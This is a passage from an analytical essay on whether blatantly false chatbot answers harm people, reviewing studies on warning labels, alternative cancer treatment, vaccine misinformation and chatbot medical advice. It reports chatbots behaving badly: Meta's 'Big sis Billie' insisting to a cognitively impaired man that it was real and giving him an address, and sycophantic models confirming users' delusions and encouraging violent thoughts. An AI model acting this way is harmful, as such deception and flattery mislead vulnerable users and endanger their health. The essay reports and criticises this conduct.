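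But the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence scored 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many participants wrote that they would be careful, but they rarely said what they would check or how. The experiment could not show whether the cards helped anyone catch an error, because Zhou and colleagues did not ask participants to find any. It also could not show whether the standard line helps, because every group saw it. A real user is also unlikely to study a set of cards, rate their importance and write a reflection on them before asking about symptoms.

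One participant said that some of the bad answers on the cards had seemed fine "before it was pointed out what was wrong with them". The cards worked for this person because they marked particular answers as bad and explained why.

Warren and colleagues tested whether notices attached to single answers helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Some participants saw a label of high or low confidence under the chatbot's answer, some saw a figure of 85 or 30 per cent, and others saw links to sources or a hedge in the answer itself. On average, participants rated the accuracy of answers with a sign of high confidence at 3.77 and those with a sign of low confidence at 3.62. The difference was the same for right and wrong answers, so the signs did not make people any better at judging them.

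A confidence label could still help if it were reliable. The two effects added up in this experiment, so if a chatbot labelled every wrong answer low confidence and every right one high, the gap between right and wrong answers would grow from about 0.15 to about 0.3 points. Readers would be twice as good at telling them apart, but still poor at it. People can also misunderstand the labels. In interviews with eight users, one took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she did not have to.

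Research on repetition supports the same conclusion. People tend to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones, which is called the illusory truth effect. In the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, a general warning that some statements might be false did not reliably reduce this effect, whether it came before people first read the statements or before they rated them. Cues that a particular statement was false slightly reversed the effect on average, so that people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. Corrections and information about an unreliable source seemed to work best. Simple labels had no reliable effect, though only five results tested them. The pooled figures measure only the extra belief that comes from repetition, so a general warning might still lower belief in new and repeated statements alike.

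When Pennycook and colleagues marked fake headlines as "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", the average accuracy rating for fake news fell from 1.76 to 1.66 on the four-point scale, while the rating for real news did not change. But participants still rated fake headlines they had already seen with the label as more accurate than unlabelled ones they had not seen before.

Telling people the answer was the only thing that made a large difference. After participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment gave their ratings, the researchers told them whether the chatbot had been right. Among those who had seen some indicator of confidence, trust in the chatbot fell by an average of 1.4 points on the five-point scale when the answer was wrong, and the different indicators no longer affected trust. These participants cared about accuracy, but most had not been able to judge it themselves.

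They could get that information only from a notice about the particular answer. To write one, the company would have to know that the answer was false, as Meta did with the crystals, and it would then be simpler to replace the answer than to print it with a correction underneath.

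## Whether people act on false health claims

People might be more careful about acting on a false health claim than about rating it accurate on a questionnaire, because acting on it may lose them money, cause them pain or shorten their lives. To show that a false claim changed what someone did, a researcher has to know that the person came across the claim, what they did next and what they would have done without it. Cancer registries record what patients did but not what they had read. Experiments control what people read, but they usually ask what people intend to do instead of recording what they do.

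### Patients who chose alternative medicine alone

The closest match to the crystal answer is a 2018 study by Skyler Johnson and colleagues at Yale of Americans who turned down ordinary treatment for curable cancers. They used a national database that covers more than 1,500 hospitals, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Forgoing Conventional Cancer Treatments for Alternative Medicine Increases Risk of Death*. The database included 1.68 million patients with breast, prostate, lung or colorectal cancer that had not spread to distant parts of the body. Of these, 281, or about one in 6,000, had refused surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy and hormone therapy in favour of unproven remedies from people without medical training.

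Johnson's team matched 280 of them with 560 conventionally treated patients of similar age, race, insurance and general health, who had the same kind of cancer at a similar stage. They then calculated *hazard ratios*, which compare how fast people in two groups die. A ratio of 2 means that, at any given time, the surviving members of one group are dying at twice the rate of those in the other.

The ratio was 2.50 for the four cancers together, 5.68 for breast cancer, 4.57 for colorectal cancer and 2.17 for lung cancer. The difference for prostate cancer could easily have been due to chance, which is not surprising, because many men live for years with an untreated prostate tumour. Among patients with colorectal cancer, 33 per cent of those who chose alternative medicine were alive after five years, against 79 per cent of those who had conventional treatment. The colorectal ratio is imprecise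 because so few people chose alternative medicine, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 1.66 to 12.61. Even the lowest of those would mean a considerably higher death rate among those who did.

These patients were not randomly assigned to treatments, so an unmeasured difference between the groups may explain part of the gap in survival. Most of the measured differences should have helped the alternative medicine group survive. Before matching, its members were younger and had fewer other illnesses. Some probably went to hospital later, when the cancer had progressed, but the database recorded only the first treatment. If so, the study underestimates how much refusing treatment altogether reduces survival.

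Two other limits matter more for the excuse. First, the database does not record which remedies the patients used or why they chose them. Some may have believed a healer or a website. Others may have decided against chemotherapy because they dreaded it and only then looked for something gentler, in which case the false claim may have changed nothing.

The study also excluded stage 4 patients, the group in Meta's example. Doctors can often cure colon cancer found early, but seldom once it has spread, so a stage 4 patient who gives up chemotherapy for quartz usually loses months or years of life rather than a cure. The hazard ratio of 4.57 does not apply to that patient, but it might apply to someone with stage 2 cancer who reads the same answer. If she believes that doctors treat even the worst cases with crystals, she could reasonably conclude that crystals would work for hers.

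These patients tended to come from richer and better-educated neighbourhoods than the patients who accepted treatment. Anyone who says that no reasonable person would refuse surgery in favour of a healer's remedy has to count them as unreasonable about this one decision. That may be fair, but no company could have identified them beforehand by looking for confusion or poor schooling.

A later and larger Yale study, *Use of Complementary and Alternative Medicine in the Management of Breast Cancer* (Ayoade, Caturegli and colleagues, 2026), examined the records of 2,157,219 American women diagnosed between 2011 and 2021. Only 273 used alternative medicine alone. After adjustment for age, stage, income and other factors, they died at 3.67 times the rate of women who had conventional treatment, and women who had no treatment died at 3.53 times that rate. The alternative remedies therefore seem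 to have done little or nothing to improve survival.

Another 568 women combined alternative and conventional treatment, and they died at 1.45 times the rate of women who had conventional treatment alone. This is probably because many of them skipped some of the recommended conventional treatment. At stage I, 35 per cent of them had radiotherapy, compared with 62 per cent of the women who relied on conventional medicine. Ayoade and colleagues could not separate out the women who had every recommended treatment and added a remedy, so they have no evidence that the remedies themselves do harm. But a patient who uses crystals alongside hospital treatment is still at risk if he skips any of that treatment.

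These patients are rare, which supports the excuse. Most people with cancer must have come across some claim about a miracle cure, yet only one woman in 7,900 relied on alternative medicine alone. However, the database contains only what patients tell their doctors, and it counts a remedy only if somebody without medical training administers it. A woman who treated herself at home would appear among the 2.3 per cent who had no treatment, and Ayoade and colleagues suspect that many users of alternative medicine are in that group. If every woman in the group used alternative medicine, the share would be one in 43. That is surely far too high, since many untreated women were old or already at stage 4, but nobody knows where the true share falls between one in 7,900 and one in 43.

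### The Americans who said they drank bleach

*Knowledge and Practices Regarding Safe Household Cleaning and Disinfection for COVID-19 Prevention* (Gharpure, Hunter and colleagues, 2020) reported an online survey of 502 adults by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Four per cent said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach in the past month to prevent coronavirus, and the figure was the same for soapy water and for other household cleaners. These results briefly made it look as though millions of Americans had done so. However, the question covered "you or a household member", so the survey would not have shown that 4 per cent of adults had done it, even if everyone had answered honestly.

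Most of the people who had reported drinking or gargling a cleaning product in the earlier survey had not answered honestly, or had not been paying attention. Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023, *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*) put the same questions to two new samples from the same source, 600 people in June 2020 and 688 in July. Each time, 4 per cent again reported doing so. The researchers also added questions to catch careless or joking respondents. In the first sample, 5.8 per cent said they had suffered a fatal heart attack, and twice as many claimed to know the meaning of "wuttlet", which isn't a word. Among the people who failed at least one such check, 38 per cent reported drinking or gargling a cleaning product, compared with 1.3 per cent of those who passed them all.

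In the second sample, the researchers also asked anyone who said yes whether they had meant it. Twelve people who had passed the earlier checks reported swallowing or gargling a cleaner. Only three confirmed the answer, and two of those said they had done it by accident. The third claimed to be 20 years old, have four children and weigh 1,900 pounds, and described the cleaning method as "YXgyvuguhih". Another participant was remembering a childhood punishment for swearing.

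Litman and colleagues conclude that unreliable respondents account for every report of drinking cleaners. This fits the second sample better than the first. In the first, about six apparently careful people said they had drunk cleaners, and nobody asked them to confirm it. Follow-up questions would probably have eliminated most of them. Litman works for CloudResearch, which sells tools for screening survey respondents, and so has an interest in finding unreliable ones. But it is hard to think of another explanation for respondents reporting that they had had fatal heart attacks.

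The reanalysis removes what looked like the best evidence that ordinary people act on absurd health claims, but it does not show that nobody did. By the rule of three, finding no cases among the 461 careful respondents in the second sample is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.65 per cent, or about 1.7 million American adults. The real number was presumably much smaller, but Litman and colleagues say only that the practice was too rare for a national survey to detect. Calls to American poison centres about disinfectants rose from 25,021 in the first three months of 2019 to 28,158 in the same months of 2020, but half of them concerned children under five, and most of the increase probably came from accidents as people cleaned their homes more often.

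Some people drink bleach when others present it as medicine. Chlorine dioxide is an industrial bleach that some people have taken as a cure for decades, and belief in it is more common in Latin America, even among some physicians. *Factors associated with the consumption of chlorine dioxide*, a survey of 3,610 people in Peru, found that some took it to prevent or treat COVID-19. The researchers circulated the questionnaire among acquaintances, so the survey is weak evidence of how common this was in the country. It does suggest that wording matters. "Drink bleach" alarms almost everyone, while "take chlorine dioxide" may sound like a prescription to someone who has never heard of it. "Healing quartz crystals" also have a familiar name, sellers and believers, unlike eating gravel.

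### Methanol in Iran

During the first months of the pandemic, a wave of methanol poisoning killed people across Iran. All 31 provinces reported cases and 26 reported deaths, according to *COVID-19 and Alcohol Poisoning*, and in some regions the death rate from poisoning was higher than that from the virus.

It is uncertain why the victims drank. Hassanian-Moghaddam, Zamani and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Double trouble* that the outbreak was "seemingly triggered" by false claims that drinking alcohol or disinfectant could prevent or treat the infection. Demand for alcohol rose, and bootleggers used bleach to remove the colour from industrial alcohol to sell it for drinking. *A cross-sectional multicenter linkage study of hospital admissions and mortality* adds that false beliefs about swallowing disinfectants were common in Iran at the time, and that some counterfeit hand sanitizers contained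 methanol.

This evidence suggests that the claim led to deaths but doesn't establish it. Sanitizer had become scarce, and many people bought alcohol only to clean their hands. Others had presumably drunk bootleg alcohol before the pandemic and would have continued anyway. To link a death to the claim, someone would have to find out what the victim had heard and why he bought the alcohol.

Even a victim who drank because of the claim was also deceived about what he was drinking. Believing that alcohol protects against a virus would mostly have made him drunk. He died because the seller had passed off methanol as ethanol, which looks and smells much the same, so common sense could not have saved him. The claim about the virus was also less plainly false to a frightened person than it is to someone reading it calmly. Health authorities were telling everybody to put alcohol on their hands because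 it kills the virus, and a person could easily infer that it might also work in the throat. The outbreak is therefore fair evidence that people who fear a disease will act on a bad medical claim, but poor evidence that they will act on a ridiculous one.

The claims that the most people acted on during the pandemic were even more plausible. *Event-Based Surveillance of Poisonings and Potentially Hazardous Exposures over 12 Months* collects media reports of people dosing themselves with hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had called a "game changer", including some overdoses and deaths. Ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, had stopped the virus in a laboratory dish, and many people misread that as evidence of a cure. Researchers in Peru had trouble finding volunteers who were not already taking it. When the human version became scarce, some people bought the version for animals.

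That contrast supports excusing statements that are obviously false. Careful survey researchers in the United States could not find one credible case of someone drinking bleach, while scientists in Peru struggled to find people who were not taking ivermectin. The two countries differ in many ways, and official treatment guidelines across Latin America backed ivermectin, so this is not a controlled comparison. Research on vaccines comes closer to one.

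### Blatant and subtle claims about vaccines

In September 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available, Sahil Loomba and colleagues asked 4,000 people in Britain and 4,000 in the United States whether they would take one. In each country, they then showed 3,000 people false claims that had circulated widely on social media and showed the other 1,000 factual information. Dunning's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine* reports that the false claims lowered the share who would "definitely" accept a vaccine by 6.2 percentage points in Britain, from 54.1 per cent, and by 6.4 points in the United States, from 42.5 per cent.

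These are large effects for a few posts, but the study measured only what people said they intended to do about a product that did not yet exist. Someone who moved from "definitely" to a hesitant yes may well have turned up for the injection six months later. The researchers also showed the posts to everyone in the misinformation group, whereas on a real platform many would have scrolled past them or never seen them. Claims that sounded scientific were more strongly associated with a drop in intent, which bears on the excuse of obvious falsity because it is what one would expect if people resist nonsense better than plausible errors.

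Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, also accounted for how many people see a claim. They first measured how 130 headlines about vaccines changed people's intention to get vaccinated, in experiments with 18,725 participants. They then used these results, crowd ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 widely viewed links from the first three months of the American vaccine rollout. Finally, they combined each prediction with Facebook's count of the people who had seen the link.

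Stories that cast doubt on vaccines but that fact-checkers had not flagged lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 2.3 percentage points per Facebook user. Flagged falsehoods lowered it by about 0.05 points, an effect 46 times smaller. The most viewed link was a true story from a respected newspaper about a doctor who died two weeks after his injection. Its headline implied that the vaccine had killed him, although the article acknowledged that the cause was uncertain. The story had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged posts combined, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024).

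A company that wants to reduce harm should take the 46-fold difference seriously, because moderators who focus on blatant falsehoods will miss most of the problem. The difference is the best evidence for the view that subtle misinformation matters more than the blatant kind, and it comes from researchers who set out to measure harm rather than to excuse anyone. Penn Engineering's summary of their work contrasts a false post about microchips in the vaccine with an accurate report of a rare death.

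But the flagged Facebook posts did little damage because few people saw them. They received about 8 million of 2.7 billion views, or 0.3 per cent. When people did see a flagged post, it lowered their intentions more than an unflagged story did. This counts against the excuse, which assumes that readers who see a blatant falsehood will dismiss it.

The experiments also cast some doubt on the idea that implausibility protects people. A separate group of participants rated the headlines for qualities including plausibility and political slant. The only quality that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine would harm the reader's health. Plausibility may still have had an effect too small to detect across 130 headlines. Fact-checkers flag posts for being false, whether or not they are absurd, so the flagged posts must have included many claims that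 an ordinary reader could not have recognised as false. Testing the excuse would require comparing those posts by how ridiculous they were, and nobody has done that.

An effect 46 times smaller can still be substantial. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen roughly estimates that the unflagged stories kept about 3 million Americans from getting vaccinated. If the same conversion holds for the flagged posts, dividing by 46 gives about 65,000 people. Both numbers depend on a chain of predictions about people's intentions, but a defender who accepts the comparison also has to accept some figure of this kind.

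The low exposure on Facebook does not carry over to a chatbot's answers. A Facebook post reaches a large audience only if people share it or a newspaper with many followers publishes it. Facebook at the time also removed some false claims about vaccines and showed others to fewer people, so the number of views may have been small partly because of the sort of rule that Meta's chatbot standards lacked. A patient who asks a chatbot how doctors treat stage 4 colon cancer will read whatever comes back, and if that is the crystal answer, its absurdity does not make him less likely to see it.

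The total harm depends on how often the model makes each kind of error. If it gives a thousand slightly wrong doses for every answer like the one about crystals, the doses will probably do more harm, but that doesn't justify keeping an answer the company already knows is false.

### Following a chatbot's advice

People do not automatically follow a chatbot's advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read about a medical problem, such as a sudden and very severe headache at the cinema, as if it were their own. They then listed the conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command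 R+), and a fourth could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, worse than the group without a chatbot, and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 per cent, about the same as that group.

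Users often left out important symptoms when they consulted the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of the conversations or slightly more, but about half the time the participant's answer did not include it. Someone defending the excuse might cite this, since a person who ignores a chatbot's good advice might ignore its bad advice too.

Participants lost correct suggestions along with wrong ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were correct. The lists therefore held about 44 per cent fewer wrong conditions than the models had suggested, but also about 31 per cent fewer correct ones. This filtering was better than choosing at random, but a patient who did no better could easily keep a wrong condition.

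The false answers in Bean and colleagues' study were the models' own mistakes, not planted by the researchers, and a few were glaring. In one conversation with a British participant, a model recommended part of an American phone number and then "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency line. Most British adults would notice something wrong with that, and in some conversations users did steer a model away from its errors. A less obvious mistake was more alarming. Two people described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

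The trial is limited evidence of how people act. Participants were not ill, lost nothing by choosing badly, and received £2.25 each. Someone with a real headache might take more care, or might panic. The models date from 2024 and newer ones make fewer medical mistakes, but the difficulty Bean and colleagues found came mainly from the conversation rather than the models' knowledge. The trial measured what people chose in an imagined situation, which is still closer to action than Shekar's earlier experiment, in which participants only said they would follow inaccurate medical advice.

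Some evidence of how people actually behave comes from individual cases. One resident doctor, writing for Johns Hopkins Medicine, describes a patient who trusted a chatbot's dramatic recommendation about a mildly abnormal test result. The patient brought it to the clinic, where the doctor could put the number in context. The doctor thought the chatbot had made the patient more engaged as well as misinformed. A false answer does less harm when someone competent can check it before the person acts, as often happens with treatments that need a prescription. Quartz doesn't need one, so people can use it as a remedy without that check.

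### The man who replaced his table salt

No competent person stopped a 60-year-old American man from taking bromide. His doctors published his case in August 2025. He came to an emergency department saying that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the doctors held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic drug. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, and the normal upper limit is 7.3. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

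*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a man who said he had read about the harmful effects of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Doctors once saw bromide poisoning often because many sedatives contained bromide, but the US Food and Drug Administration eliminated its use between 1975 and 1989.

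The case is weaker evidence against the excuse than it looks, because nobody knows what ChatGPT told the man. A doctor would find putting sodium bromide on food about as sensible as treating cancer with quartz, and he did it every day. But his doctors had no record of the conversation and could only infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. He had read that bromide can replace chloride, and they thought this probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. If so, the answer may have been true, and he misapplied it.

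They asked ChatGPT 3.5 a similar question themselves, about what could replace chloride. The answer included bromide and a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account believable but doesn't confirm it. It also suggests that the fault was an omission rather than a plain falsehood. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms of service, which say that its products are not meant for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

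The error was hardly obvious to a layman either. Bromide and chloride are chemically similar, the two salts look alike, and few people today have heard of bromide poisoning. The man had no history of mental illness, and his college study of nutrition inspired the experiment. He was able to carry out the swap without knowing enough chemistry to see why he shouldn't. The bromide seems to have caused his paranoia, so screening users for signs of psychosis would probably not have protected him in time.

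The case shows that a person can act for months on something he read in a chatbot's answer, without asking a doctor, and badly harm himself. It doesn't show how often this happens, and since the man already wanted to give up chloride, he might have found bromide some other way.

None of these studies measured whether people act on a blatantly false answer from an AI model. A researcher could partly test this by planting such answers in a trial like Bean's and counting how many participants changed their course of action. No ethics committee would allow the same test on people with cancer. Chatbot companies could search their own records for people who acted on false answers, since users who follow a bad answer sometimes come back to ask why it isn't working.

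## What happens when users with impaired judgement are told something false

Few people with impaired judgement take part in experiments on false statements, so most of the evidence about them comes from individual cases, chat logs and medical records. Thongbue Wongbandue's case is unusually well documented because his family gave Reuters the transcript of his chats.

### The man who set out to meet Billie

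Wongbandue was a retired chef in New Jersey who had a stroke in 2017, on his 68th birthday. He recovered physically, but his family said he never regained the focus he needed to cook for a living. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

At some point Wongbandue began exchanging messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a variant of a chatbot character that Meta had launched with Kendall Jenner in 2023. Horwitz reports that his first message was the letter "T", apparently a typing slip, and that the exchange runs to about a thousand words. Wongbandue treated the character as a sister at first. In garbled messages he mentioned his stroke and his confusion, and he never asked for romantic role play. The chatbot flirted with him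 anyway and proposed meeting in person.

He asked whether Billie was kidding him, and then asked repeatedly whether she was real. The chatbot replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where she lived, it gave him 123 Main Street, Apartment 404, in New York, and the door code BILLIE4U.

The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the character's name, but a blue tick, which Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic, appeared next to its picture. The chat opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen.

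On 25 March 2025 he packed a bag. Linda, who thought somebody was luring him to the city to rob him, put their daughter Julie on the phone, took him on an errand and finally hid his phone. The police told the family they could not stop him, but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. At 8.45 that evening he set off for the station at a jog. About half an hour later he fell near a university car park, injuring his head and neck, and stopped breathing. He died on 28 March, aged 76, after three days on life support.

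When the family opened his messages, Julie saw at once that Billie was an AI, though her father had believed otherwise. The address alone might have warned many people, since 123 Main Street is a typical address on sample forms and 404 is the error code for a missing web page. But Linda, a retired nurse whose judgement nobody has questioned, did not realise until Julie told her, and her first response was "It's a what?" Recognising the falsehood took some knowledge of chatbots as well as unimpaired judgement.

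Wongbandue also became suspicious, as people who defend the excuse expect users to do when they read an absurd claim. The claim seemed too good to be true, so he checked, but he asked only the chatbot, which reassured him with another false statement.

One death cannot show how often this happens, or how many other confused users have laughed at Billie and closed the chat. It also can't show that he would have stayed at home if the chatbot had told him the truth. Julie thinks he probably would have, but he had already dismissed warnings from his wife and daughter. He could have fallen on any hurried walk in the dark. His case also involved a flattering claim from a character he liked, which is different from a claim about colon cancer.

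The assurances were consistent with the content standards that Reuters saw, which did not bar chatbots from telling users they were real people. Four months after Wongbandue's death, a reporter who tried Meta's characters received similar assurances, and Big sis Billie suggested a date at a real rooftop bar near Penn Station. Meta declined to comment on the death.

### How a conversation feeds a false belief

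Wongbandue got his false belief from the chatbot, but in many reported cases of *delusion* (a fixed belief that contrary evidence does not shift), the user supplies the idea. For example, a man under strain writes that his neighbour may be watching him. The model, whose training has rewarded it for pleasing people, agrees that the neighbour's behaviour is suspicious. He takes this as a second opinion in his favour and becomes more confident. He then adds his sister's odd phone call and a van parked outside, and the model agrees that these fit too.

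Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users, harms them in combination with their existing vulnerability and the way they use the chatbot.

This process changes what seems obviously false to the user. By the time the model confirms that an intelligence agency has recruited the man's sister, he has already accepted everything that leads up to that claim. A stranger would find it absurd, but for him it is only a small step further.

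Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether a delusional spiral requires faulty reasoning. They simulated a user who is unsure about a factual question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and updates her belief exactly as probability theory prescribes. She starts at 50 per cent confidence and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds.

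In each round the user voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the falsehood. In an impartial reply, it reports one of the two at random. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever single piece of evidence best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to make it up. The share of sycophantic replies is *π*. The user knows how strong the evidence is, but assumes every reply is impartial.

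Each reply therefore multiplies her odds by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5 in the direction it points. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she becomes 99 per cent sure of the falsehood, or odds of 99 to 1. Since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² about 130, that takes 12 more misleading replies than accurate ones. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this is below (2/3)¹², or 0.8 per cent. With a chatbot that always flatters, half of users spiral, because users tend to become sure of whichever opinion they voice first. In 10,000 simulated conversations at each level of *π*, even one sycophantic reply in ten significantly raised the rate of spirals.

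Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to choosing which true item to report. Spirals became rarer, but flattery still caused them. When the user voices the false opinion, an impartial chatbot supports it 40 per cent of the time. A flattering but truthful chatbot can support it whenever at least one of the two items does, which happens 64 per cent of the time (1 − (3/5)²).

A user who had been warned that the chatbot might flatter her, and who kept estimating how much it did, was much safer than an unsuspecting one. But a moderately flattering chatbot still misled her more often than an impartial one did. The risk fell once more than about half of the replies were sycophantic, because she noticed the flattery. Combining the warning with a truthful chatbot did not remove the risk either.

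The first user calculates perfectly but is wrong about the chatbot, so the word "ideal" fits the warned user better. Neither has a friend, a newspaper or a doctor to consult, as most people do, and neither loses sleep or becomes manic, so the simulation can't predict how many real people will spiral. But it does weaken the assumption that only an unreasonable person could come to believe something outlandish. It also shows the limits of the rule Meta lacked, because a chatbot that never made a false statement could still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell them.

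Some real users have behaved like the warned user. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who within weeks came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. On a chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering him, but he kept spiralling.

### What the chat logs contain

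*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs held 391,562 messages, so the researchers used a language model to label them and compared a sample of its labels with their own.

More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. In 21.2 per cent, the chatbot presented itself as sentient, similar to Billie's claim "I'm REAL". About 15.5 per cent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

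Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. These statements may keep people talking, or they may emerge only after people have talked for a long time. The study also had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. Flattery might be just as common in their logs, and if so, it would not be enough to explain what happened to these 19 users.

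The best source on how common such conversations are is the study by Sharma and colleagues of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They rated 0.076 per cent, or about one in 1,300, as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because the model confirmed a delusion or fabricated information. In 0.048 per cent, or about one in 2,100, they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and often that the user had acted on it. Some of these users had ended relationships, moved home or confronted supposed conspirators. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

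The conversations tended to get worse as they went on. In a typical cluster, users moved from a first suspicion to elaborate stories of surveillance, asking "am I crazy?" along the way, while Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Distortion was more likely among users who were emotionally attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. In a separate set of rated chats, those with at least moderate potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average, so training a model on such ratings risks rewarding harmful behaviour.

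Sharma and colleagues regard the figure of 0.048 per cent as a lower bound, because people who act on a false belief may never return to the chat to mention it. But other errors may inflate the figure. A classifier that reads only one person's account cannot check whether his colleagues really are plotting against him, so it may count some true beliefs as distorted. The figures are also shares of conversations, not of people.

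### What doctors have recorded

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, his group searched nearly 54,000 Danish patient records for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" and found 38 patients, about one in 1,400, whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their mental illness. The most common problem was worsening delusions, and others involved suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and mania.

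The researchers say their study does not show cause and effect. Mentions of harm in the records increased over time, but Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. Some patients in the records also used chatbots in ways that may have helped them, such as to understand their symptoms or ease loneliness.

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) found the 28 cases at Vanderbilt University Medical Center by searching the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care. The 28 patients were 0.013 per cent of the total. The researchers compared them with 17 patients who also had psychotic disorders but used AI harmlessly, for example to find recipes.

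This was a first psychotic episode for 17 of the 28 (61 per cent), compared with 3 of the 17 harmless users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early stages of psychosis may be especially susceptible. Alternatively, doctors may ask more questions when they first meet a patient, and so be more likely to hear about a chatbot.

The raters also judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had become the subject of the delusion in six. They thought it had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. Even a first episode of psychosis seldom occurred without earlier psychiatric problems, since 25 of the 28 patients had taken psychiatric medication before.

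Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. But many more people were using chatbots by then, and Bergson and colleagues do not claim that the model caused the increase.

### Cause, aggravation or coincidence

*AI psychosis* is a popular label rather than an established diagnosis. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, the evidence so far cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse. A person might merely have been using a chatbot when he fell ill.

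Illness can also lead people to chatbots. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who thought online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He avoided drinking water because he feared it would dissolve the messages. He started spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only after six weeks of medication had done little for him. Anyone who saw only his later chat logs might have blamed the chatbot for delusions he already had.

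In *You're Not Crazy* (2025), Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues describe "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional they treated in San Francisco, whose brother had died three years earlier. She had never been psychotic, but she had a history of depression and was taking a prescribed stimulant. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

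ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and as she grew more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy." A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with him. Her delusions disappeared with treatment.

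Her delusions returned three months later, after she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and again lost sleep, this time while travelling. She was now using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the chatbot had done little to encourage her. Pierre and colleagues accept that this relapse supports the view that chatbots may be coincidental to such delusions. But they conclude from the logs of the first episode that the chatbot played an active part in forming her delusions, unlike a television that a patient believes is sending him messages. Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University neuropsychiatrist, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause, but that its replies seemed to reinforce her delusions while she was short of sleep and emotionally vulnerable.

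The evidence as a whole seems to give fair support to the claim that a chatbot's agreement can worsen a delusion, and much less to the claim that it can cause one in a healthy person. The first claim is enough to count against the excuse that a statement was obviously false, because a statement that makes an ill person worse does harm even if that person would have been ill without it.

### Grief, lost sleep and youth

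Ms. A's doctors said she had a firm understanding of how language models work. A company checking her knowledge of AI on an ordinary day would have had no reason to worry about her. She had been grieving for three years, and her sleeplessness lasted only a couple of nights.

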